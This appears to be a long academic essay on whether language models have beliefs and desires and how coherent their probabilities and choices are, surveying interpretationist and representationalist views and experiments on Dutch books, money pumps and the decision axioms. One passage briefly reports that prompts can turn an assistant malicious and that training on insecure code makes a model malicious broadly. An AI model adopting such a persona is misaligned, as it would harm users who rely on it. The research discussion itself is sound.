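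The comparison with a magic eight ball is unfair to a consultant who is often right, and a machine can be coherent even if its users speak imprecisely. Recht's point about measurement is harder to answer. If a manager tells the controller to keep the pump safe but not to be silly about it, somebody has to turn that into −100 for running a cracked pump and −15 for a shutdown. We can use decision theory to check whether choices based on those numbers are consistent, but not whether the numbers are what the manager meant.

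Most Bayesians would accept this, since the theory never claimed to supply an agent's utilities. They would add that the controller has to do something in any case. If it keeps the pump running, it acts as if the unlisted dangers were small enough to ignore, and it seems better to state that assumption openly, where someone can question it. One could give the catch-all a range of credences instead of a single number, though the controller would then need a further rule for choosing when different numbers in the range favour different actions. (Many people dislike bets with unknown odds, and so do some language models.)

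Bayesians also have practical ways to allow for possibilities they have not listed. A plant's records may show what share of past breakdowns had causes nobody had thought of, say 3%, and what those breakdowns cost on average. A Bayesian can use these figures to give the catch-all a rough credence and utility, if future surprises resemble past ones.

A machine can also test its whole table against the evidence, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommended in 2013. In the example with the loose cable, the first controller should have expected about six false alarms in sixty readings from a sound pump, and many more alarms from a cracked one. It got no alarms at all, so it had good reason to think something was missing from its table, even without a column for the missing possibility. It could have stopped the pump and called an engineer.

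This check goes beyond Bayes' rule, which can only move credence among the hypotheses the machine already has, but the machine still has to come up with a new hypothesis. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that an agent that discovers a new possibility should keep the ratios between its old credences the same. Their rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get or help the agent think of it. A language model might help with that, because it has learned from many descriptions of faulty equipment and could suggest a loose cable. The controller could then give the suggestion a credence and calculate as before, though its list may still be incomplete.

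## Do machines have beliefs and desires that could be rational?

The pump controller has credences because an engineer stored some numbers in it and called them credences. Nobody did this for large language models, so we have to ask whether a model has credences at all before we can ask whether they are coherent. A thermostat on a sunny wall leaves the heating off while the rest of the house is cold. It is badly placed, but it is neither rational nor irrational, because it has no beliefs or desires to assess. If language models are like thermostats in this respect, a model that contradicts itself is a poor instrument but not an irrational one.

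### Beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour

Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed this view in the 1970s and 1980s. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that anything we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a machine doesn't need to be conscious or have any particular kind of brain to have beliefs and desires.

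Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three tests for whether an explanation works well enough. It should predict accurately, it should do so in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and its predictions should be easy to derive. Suppose someone explains an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground. We can't tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall, so the explanation predicts almost nothing. But if a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

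The thermostat probably fails these tests. We can predict that the heating will come on by saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but the rule "its switch closes below 19°C" gives the same prediction, is just as easy to use and is more precise. Dennett, however, was willing to call a thermostat a believer of the very simplest kind. If he was right, we can assess whether a thermostat is rational, though it has hardly any beliefs or desires to assess.

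A language model has no such simple alternative description. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking it what Lu is like. It might answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a history professor. A full explanation would involve the training text and billions of learned numbers, and nobody could use it to make the prediction. Even if the model makes up a job at Harvard for Lu, we might correctly predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself about everything, attributing beliefs to it would be useless, and interpretationists would conclude that it had none.

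Lederman and Mahowald's second argument is based on new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who is recognisably Robespierre. If no earlier text used that name for him, the model cannot have copied the connection, and on a standard theory a new name refers to somebody only if whoever introduces it intends it to. So the model seems to have had an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them, so its words are meaningless. Neither argument should persuade someone undecided, because one starts from the claim that the name refers to Robespierre and the other from the claim that models lack intentions.

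### Looking for beliefs inside the machine

Representationalists require more than successful prediction. For them, a belief that the pump is cracked is an internal state that represents the crack and has the right effects on what the machine then thinks and does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024; revised version published 2026) examines what researchers have found inside models.

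Their main example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the rules or the board. Researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But it might have learned the rules itself and reconstructed the position from a record of the moves, so this result does not prove that the model keeps track of the board. The researchers therefore edited the internal activity so that a black square would read as white. The model's next moves suited the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using a representation of the board.

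Representing things is not enough for having beliefs, since a map does that too. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether these guide action steadily enough to count as beliefs. Programs that write software offer some evidence that they do, since they break a job into parts, test their code and change their plans when a test fails. But users set their goals, and each session starts with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

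Other writers think talk of a model's beliefs is only a useful pretence. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) treats what chatbots tell us much like statements in fiction. We can predict that Sherlock Holmes will examine the footprints by supposing he believes the gardener is lying, even though Holmes is fictional and has no beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to AI systems.

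An example from Anthropic illustrates the worry. One of its models continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, without knowing that he wants the same job. The model had David give her a lukewarm one. To write this, the network had to represent what David wanted, but it does not follow that anything in the computer wanted a job. An interpretationist can reply that David's desire predicts only what David does in the story, not how the model will answer its next question about French history.

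Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls a model's states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let people discuss a system that behaves as if it had beliefs without first agreeing on whether the beliefs are real. Quasi-beliefs are enough for much of decision theory, because a bookmaker can profit from inconsistent quasi-credences as easily as from inconsistent credences. But they are not enough to justify criticising a machine for being irrational, since we do not criticise a thermostat even though it can also be described as having quasi-beliefs.

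### Does interpretation make rationality trivial?

Interpretationists work out what a machine believes by assuming it is rational. Asking whether it is rational may then seem pointless, because they chose the beliefs and desires that would make it so. The same problem arose for the claim that machines maximise expected utility, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

Attributing beliefs and desires to a machine has content if we do it before seeing the behaviour they have to explain. Suppose we don't know a pump controller's credence that its pump is cracked, but we know that it loses 100 by running a cracked pump. It shuts the pump down when a shutdown costs 15 and keeps it running when a shutdown costs 25. If it is maximising expected utility, its credence is between 0.15 and 0.25. We can then predict that, without new evidence, it will shut the pump down when a shutdown costs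 10 and keep it running when a shutdown costs 40. If it shuts the pump down at 40, that choice would require a credence of at least 0.40, so no single credence fits all its choices.

We could still explain that choice by assuming a special dislike of the number 40, but an explanation that needs a new assumption for every surprise fails the test of power, as the apple's desire does.

Interpretationism also leaves room for mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people have beliefs even though beliefs and desires do not explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue. A machine only has to be predictable enough, so it can have beliefs and still be incoherent about many things. How many is a matter for experiment. Interpretationism does exclude a believer with no rationality at all. Representationalists may have to accept something similar. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic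 Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: it should usually be true where we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different subjects, and help produce what the system does. The second condition requires coherence. On either theory, then, a machine with beliefs is already rational to some degree, and the open question is how far its rationality extends.

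### The giant lookup table

Good's imaginary machine, which stores a suitable answer to every possible question, is a harder case for interpretationists. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in a 1981 argument. In his version, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

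This machine can be a counterexample to a definition of belief even though nobody could build it. Even if a person could make only ten different remarks at each turn, a conversation with a hundred turns could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Lederman and Mahowald discuss a related case, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which produced its replies from a small set of stored patterns. Someone who talked to ELIZA for an hour might credit it with beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say this would be a mistake, because describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders. The same argument does not apply to Block's machine, which makes no blunders and has a table far too long for anyone to use. The easiest way to predict its behaviour accurately is to suppose that it has beliefs, so by the three tests it does have them.

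An interpretationist can accept this result. Anyone who finds it absurd has to add a condition about how the machine produces its answers, which moves them towards representationalism. The choice matters less for actual language models, because they cannot be tables of this kind. They store far too few numbers to hold a separate reply to every conversation, so they have to generalise. In the Othello experiments, researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model played those games just as well as the others. So Block's machine is a problem for interpretationism, but only weak evidence that language models have no beliefs.

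### One number for sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measures how well attributing beliefs to language models predicts their behaviour. People had argued for years about whether it does, without measuring it. Smolin and Wilder reason that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about it.

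They used 500 cases in each of three domains.

| Domain | What the model sees | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's age, weight, illnesses and habits | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf | A partial transcript of a game in which some players have secret roles | Whether a particular player is a werewolf |
| Social science | A description of a survey experiment with two conditions | Whether the average result is higher in the first condition |

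For each case they gave the model 16 prompts, and in each one told it to reason before answering. Three asked how probable the claim was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for a decision, but specified when to say yes, in three ways:

- **A threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
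- **A bet:** accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- **Two costs:** decide whether to screen, if missing a real case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

These instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected points. If its credence is p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.20. Each instruction had four versions, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model with a credence of 0.25 should therefore say yes to all three versions at 20% and no to all three at 33.3%.

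Smolin and Wilder then looked for a number z between 0 and 1 for each case. They assumed that the probabilities a model reports are centred on z, and that its decisions follow this formula:

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient or game in the domain. β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated these values from one set of cases. To test them on another set, they calculated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also calculated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

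They scored the predictions by a concordance index, which compares pairs of patients where the model chose to screen one and not the other. The index is the share of pairs in which the formula gave a higher chance of screening to the patient the model chose, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the single number accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions varied only loosely with z. Giving each case two numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, did not improve the predictions.

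For the strongest models, the formula also predicted decisions unlike those used to fit it. When Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the remaining one, the index was close to 1. For weaker models, the predictions got considerably worse. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability also contained over 90% of the predictive information in all the other answers combined. This evidence is more convincing than the earlier finding that models accept work in line with their stated chances of success, because each model answered the prompts separately.

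A good fit does not by itself show that a model obeys decision theory. Because each prompt has its own α and β, a model could ignore the payoffs and still fit the formula, as long as it ranked the patients consistently. Smolin and Wilder therefore also checked whether each model switched from no to yes at the level of z set by its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the right level under all three kinds of instruction. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes under the equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since a risk-averse model would do the same.

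The fit also does not test the model's desires, since most of the prompts told it what to value. It does not show that the model's beliefs are accurate either, since a model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones could fit perfectly. A short program that added up points for age and diabetes and compared the total with a threshold could also fit perfectly, though it could not play Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also studied only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what models do.

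Another worry is that the number might describe the patient and not the model. A 70-year-old with diabetes looks ill to almost any competent judge, so one judge's decisions would predict another's. Another of their experiments addresses this by keeping the case the same. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and were asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. In a follow-up with all 16 prompts, answers given after one piece of reasoning usually predicted other answers after the same piece better than they predicted answers after a different one. So the number reflects the model's preceding reasoning as well as the facts of the case, which makes it less clear whose belief the number represents.

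### Who or what has the beliefs?

Coherence is a requirement on a single agent's credences. If Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and Bob has a credence of 0.5 that it won't, they disagree, but neither is incoherent. Suppose a model gives the first credence in one conversation and the second in another. The trained network is incoherent if it is the believer, but if each conversation is a separate believer, the two merely disagree.

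*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates for what might have the beliefs and desires. The network is a natural choice because everything it learned in training is available in every conversation. But it does not change during a conversation, so it cannot come to believe something the user has just told it. Its behaviour also varies greatly with context, and when Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in 2025, they concluded that no set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough.

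The hardware is a worse choice because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles many unrelated conversations at once.

The remaining candidate for the believer is the network as it runs on one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which stays the same believer even if the company switches to a different network halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, citing an experiment on how Claude writes verse. Researchers asked it for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activity for the word "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the new line, and later steps drew on it until the line ended with that word. If a different network took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would receive the text so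 far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". For a representationalist, the switch replaces one set of mental states with another. An interpretationist has less reason to count two believers, especially if the second network behaves much as the first would have.

The same experiment helps to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the unchanging network persist through a conversation, and that these are too little to make a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, has read a hundred tokens (words or parts of words), its next step can draw on 64,000 separate links to its earlier processing. The number of links is weak evidence of a lasting believer, since a spreadsheet can have as many. The plan to write "rabbit" is better evidence, because it is the kind of state that connects a person's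 thoughts from one moment to the next.

Even one conversation can seem to contain more than one believer. Users sometimes find a prompt that makes a polite assistant malicious, and its aims and opinions then appear to change. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character that the network can adopt. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can also make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which suggests that the training strengthened a whole character.

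Researchers have studied a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model acts as its ordinary assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but it becomes strong for the fraudulent email when the model adopts a malicious persona. Another pattern, which tracks whether the model treats a claim as true, also depends on the persona. A researcher who uses a probe to find out what the model believes may therefore be detecting the beliefs of one of its personas.

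These choices bring back the worry about triviality. We could make any machine coherent by assigning each of its answers to a different believer, since no believer would then contradict itself. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman therefore let us separate two believers only if doing so helps us predict the system better. Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to treating either the network or the conversation as the believer, since answers after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers after another, though usually less well. There may be no single correct unit for every purpose.

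For someone who relies on the machine, the useful unit to assess is whatever has to act consistently. Suppose a plant runs its pumps through a hundred conversations with the same model. A bookmaker who sold a bet on rain in one conversation and a bet on no rain in another would take 0.10 from the plant whether or not it rained, even if each conversation were coherent on its own. Researchers can test for this kind of inconsistency by asking each question in a new conversation. Asking all the questions in one conversation makes the test easier to pass, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones agree.

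## How coherent are today's models when tested?

Language models rarely have circular preferences over simple options such as investments, and they usually become more consistent when they reason before answering. But many still give inconsistent probabilities, and their choices can depend on the order of the options or on the role a user gives them. Researchers can find such faults without knowing any correct answers, because coherence depends only on whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

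### Tests that need no correct answers

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes separate tests for a model's probabilities, for its purchases, and for its beliefs and preferences together. To test probabilities, a researcher asks for the probabilities of several related claims, and a computer then looks for the bets against them that guarantee the largest profit. The bettor's profit is:

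profit = b₁ × (t₁ − p₁) + b₂ × (t₂ − p₂) + …

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first claim, and t₁ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The stake b₁ is negative if the bettor sells the bet instead of buying it. The sizes of the stakes can total at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could increase the profit without limit by betting more. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee, so a coherent model scores 0.

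An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain scores 0.05, because the bettor sells the agent half of each bet for 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains.

The computer has to consider all the claims at once, because checking them in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose exactly one of the pumps A, B and C will be the first to fail, and a model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C". Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but exactly two of the three claims must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 2 instead of 1.8. If each bet costs 0.6 and pays 1 when it wins, a bettor who buys all three makes a certain profit of 0.2, or about 0.07 per bet.

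The test of purchases uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Suppose a model buys supplies for the plant. In the first week a litre of oil costs $1 and a filter costs $2, and the model spends $10 on 2 litres and 4 filters. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on 4 litres and 2 filters. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so its first purchase implies that it prefers the first basket, and its second implies the opposite.

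We can score the inconsistency by how much the budgets must shrink to remove it. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of what the model spent, neither basket was affordable in the other week, and the contradiction disappears. The score is therefore 0.8, and a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. The test also checks for contradictions across longer chains of purchases.

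A model could pass both tests and still fail to act on its beliefs. The joint test, based on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of credences and one utility function can together explain all of a model's choices under uncertainty. Suppose the model can buy "crack" tickets, which pay $1 if a pump is cracked, and "sound" tickets, which pay $1 if it is not.

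| Budget | Price of a crack ticket | Price of a sound ticket | Crack tickets bought | Sound tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.30 | $0.70 | 17 | 7 |
| $100 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 60 | 110 |

The test assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more to a rich agent than to a poor one. On that assumption, an agent whose purchases leave it richer if there is a crack must have a credence of at least 0.30 that there is one, because otherwise it would do better to move some money to the sound tickets. By the same reasoning, the purchases on the larger budget imply a credence of at most 0.20. No single credence is consistent with both choices, but the model still passes the test of purchases because it could not have afforded the larger basket with $10.

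Andrews scores this kind of failure by shrinking the larger number in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears when the larger number is multiplied by 60 ÷ 110, or about 0.55, because the 110 sound tickets then no longer count as more than the 60 crack tickets. He knew of no study that had applied such a joint test to a language model's choices.

### What a pass leaves open

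The theorems show that an agent with suitable credences and utilities always passes the tests, and that if a model passes, some credences or utilities fit every answer it gave. In that case, no further test of the same answers could show that it fell short of the standard.

As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a model can pass without actually having those credences or utilities. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods gets a perfect score for its purchases, because an agent whose utility was the product of the two quantities would buy exactly the same things. The program might just be following a fixed rule to split its budget in half. The tests also cover only the questions they include, so another question could still reveal a contradiction. Since the tests don't restrict what the credences and utilities are, a model with absurd beliefs and terrible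 aims can pass all of them.

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in problems about risk, waiting, sharing money and buying food. Its purchases had an average consistency score above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. Andrews points out that each problem had only two goods and that there were fairly few budgets, which leaves less room for a contradiction. In the extreme case where prices never change, any series of purchases counts as consistent as long as the buyer spends the whole budget each time. The scores also depended on the wording of the choices. So GPT-3.5 was consistent on those problems, but that isn't enough to conclude that it had stable preferences in general.

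### The four axioms, with and without reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Olmo3 and Llama 3.1 families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. They compared versions that reason before answering with versions that answer immediately.

| Axiom | What they asked | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A choice such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked again with the options in the other order | The answer changes, or the model says it cannot compare them |
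| Transitivity | Every pair from three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life | The answers run in a circle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two mixed with the same third option | The preference reverses |

The versions that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues think it makes little sense to use the other versions for economic decisions, because they often fail even these basic requirements.

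The comparison is useful, but the questions on continuity and independence included an instruction to make as much money as possible. A model following that instruction can pass by calculating average payoffs, so these questions test arithmetic at least as much as preferences. An agent that refuses all risk would also pass the continuity test, even though continuity is the axiom that rules out such an agent. It would take the $20 until the chance of $30 reached 100%, then switch once. Andrews notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite list of options.

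A model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote that an AI cannot receive money, reversed its position several times and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then made the sensible choice, the $30.

Reasoning had a clearer effect on choices about gambles. Tak and colleagues had models choose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payout was 5% to 15% higher or lower. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, it nearly always took the option with the higher average, though this time the researchers had not told it to maximise money. The averages often had little effect on the choices of models that did not reason.

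### Unknown odds

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models avoid bets with unknown odds. One urn held 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and another held 50 in an unspecified mixture. The model chose an urn and won a prize, such as $30, if the ball drawn from it was red. Most models chose the urn with the known mixture almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo3-7B's version without reasoning seemed unaffected by the unknown odds, but its choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

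This shows a strong dislike of unknown odds but does not prove incoherence. A coherent agent could choose the known urn every time because it thought the other one probably had slightly fewer red balls. To catch an inconsistency, the researchers would also have to offer the prize for drawing black, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he devised the problem in 1961. An agent that strictly preferred the known urn for both colours would have to give red and black each a probability below 0.5 in the other urn, but the two must add up to 1 because every ball is either red or black.

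Even then, not everyone would call the agent irrational. It might have a range of credences and judge each option by the credence that gives it the lowest expected value. If its credence in red for the unknown urn ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, that urn would be worth 0.3 × $30 = $9 to it, and the known urn $15. Andrews says some people might want such caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. Economists have developed tests for such rules too, so a researcher who wants to allow them can choose a weaker standard in advance.

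### Fear and anger

People take fewer risks when they are afraid, and Tak and colleagues tested whether models do the same. They induced emotions either by telling the model to pretend to feel one or by adding a pattern associated with emotional text to the model's internal activity.

Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to act afraid, no matter how good the odds were. When told to act angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum. Adding the patterns directly had smaller effects, and the model still responded to the odds. Both methods slightly lowered the scores on the four axioms, and stronger emotions lowered them more.

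An agent that never gambles can be perfectly coherent, since its utilities may give great weight to avoiding bad outcomes. The inconsistency appears only when we compare the fearful model with the calm one. Anyone who needs a model to make the same decision in the same situation should worry more about this inconsistency than about the small fall in the scores, because one sentence in the prompt could reverse the decision. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made the models more consistent when no emotion was induced, but also more sensitive to induced emotions. In its written reasoning, the model often treats the emotion as a premise and works out what a frightened person would do.

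### Could a trader profit?

Tak and colleagues asked each model for the most it would pay for objects such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella, and for the least it would accept to sell them. People usually ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug, but the models asked for less than they would pay. With reasoning on and no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B would pay an average of $7.89 and sell for an average of $5.17.

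Although the human habit is odd, no dealer can profit from it, whereas the model could be used as a money pump. A dealer could sell it the objects at $7.89 and buy them back at $5.17, making about $2.72 on each and ending up with the same objects. The researchers suspected that the model was pricing as if the seller wanted to get rid of the object, so they tried a version in which it had received the object as a gift and somebody else asked to buy it. The average selling price was then $4.13, still far below the buying price. They suggest that training models to be helpful may make them less likely to ask for a high price. However, the model only stated its prices, and it might have detected the loss if a dealer had traded with it repeatedly in one conversation.

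In 2025 A. Chadwick, A. Kahng and J. Kipper showed more directly how to exploit models. According to Andrews, they built Dutch books from models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their circular preferences. They also corrected the models' outputs afterwards, which is attractive because it needs no retraining. But a correction that only makes the numbers consistent may make a decision worse, as in the earlier example of lowering a credence from 0.2 to 0.1.

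### Choices in a single word

Many people use models without giving them time to reason. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single letter. They described each investment by its expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies), from 10% to 55%. For the seven models with public weights, they measured directly how strongly the model favoured each letter. For the other five, they mostly estimated this by asking the same question many times.

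When one investment had a higher return and less risk than another, every model preferred it. Circular preferences were rare. Eleven models scored at least 0.95 for transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed something that should not have mattered. In one test both options were the same investment, so a consistent model should have chosen each letter half the time. In another they added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. (Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.)

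| Model | Treats identical options equally | Transitivity | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

A score of 0.5 for ignoring the third option means that adding it changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 3, and a score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. The choice need not change, because a model that favours one investment by 100 to 1 will still nearly always choose it at 33 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of investments is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, so the choice becomes unreliable only when two options are nearly equal.

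They also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, with the formula:

utility = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

All twelve models had a positive β, meaning they gave up some return to reduce risk, but the largest value was nearly four times the smallest. For example, one investment might have a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. Under the formula, the riskier investment is better if β is below about 0.0057, so Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with 0.005, should choose it, and GPT-4o, with 0.007, should choose the safer one. Both choices are coherent, so a customer who switched provider could get different advice without either model having made a mistake. The formula fitted some models much better than others, and it fitted Claude 4.6 Sonnet worst.

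### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model might give coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it makes a decision. In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against their own stated beliefs, for example by betting that an event would not happen after calling it likely. They also found that the probabilities models gave after seeing evidence differed from those implied by the models' earlier answers. The average gap was as large as 30% for some models, including ones that answered the underlying questions accurately.

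A bet in the wrong direction is an obvious fault, but smaller mismatches are harder to detect, because we usually don't know a model's utilities. A doctor who thinks a disease has a probability of 10% may reasonably treat it or not, depending on the treatment. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found conditions that a model should satisfy whatever its utilities are:

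- Once we know the probability a model stated, its decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill.
- As the stated probability rises, the model's decisions should shift towards those that make more sense for a patient who is ill.

To see why the first condition matters, suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses fifty as ill and fifty as healthy. If twenty of the first group and ten of the second have the disease, the 30% is accurate for the hundred as a whole. But the model evidently used information about individual patients in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated probability.

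Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used records of heart disease and diabetes, and two models of childhood illness built by a paediatric expert. For each of 200 cases per illness, they asked the language model for a probability in one conversation, and in another asked it to choose between diagnosing the illness, ruling it out and declining to decide. They repeated everything five times.

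All sixteen combinations of model and illness violated the first condition, though the violations were usually small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1. Some of this may be harmless rounding, since a model that gives 30% for anything between 25% and 35% leaves out information it could still use in its decision.

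The models did better on the second condition. Nine combinations clearly satisfied it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever clearly violated it. These results fit reasonably well with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single number predicts most of a strong model's answers about a case.

But a model whose decisions match its stated probabilities may still have incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of high blood pressure, and puts the chance of heart disease at 40% with high blood pressure and 20% without it. Its overall estimate for heart disease should then be 30%. When Yamin and colleagues checked sums like this, the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program, and none was reliably the best. The models whose decisions best matched their probabilities did not necessarily have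 the most coherent probabilities, so a single score for rationality would hide this difference.

### Why the results conflict

Some disagreements come from how researchers treat the order of the options. Tak and colleagues counted a model as failing if its answer changed with the order. Buchanan and Foster asked most questions in both orders and averaged the strength of the preference before they scored it. Suppose a model favours fund X over fund Y by 2 to 1, and favours whichever option comes first by 5 to 1. Averaging over both orders recovers the 2 to 1, so the model can look consistent. But a customer who asks once will probably get whichever fund came first. Averaging is therefore the right way to test whether a model has a stable preference, but not to predict what the customer will get.

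This may also explain why models that answered immediately did well in Buchanan and Foster's study but badly in Tak and colleagues', even though both studies included Qwen3-8B. Tak and colleagues' gambles were never more than 15% better or worse than the sure sum. An order effect can easily decide a choice that close, but it will rarely matter when one investment is much better than the other.

Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which giving models a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their purchases substantially less consistent. He recommends using one role throughout a test, because an economist and a biologist needn't want the same things. He does count it as a failure if a model's answer changes when the researcher rewords the problem. Using one role is fair if the question is whether any one character is coherent, but a company that uses the same model in several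 roles can still lose money when its answers in those roles contradict each other.

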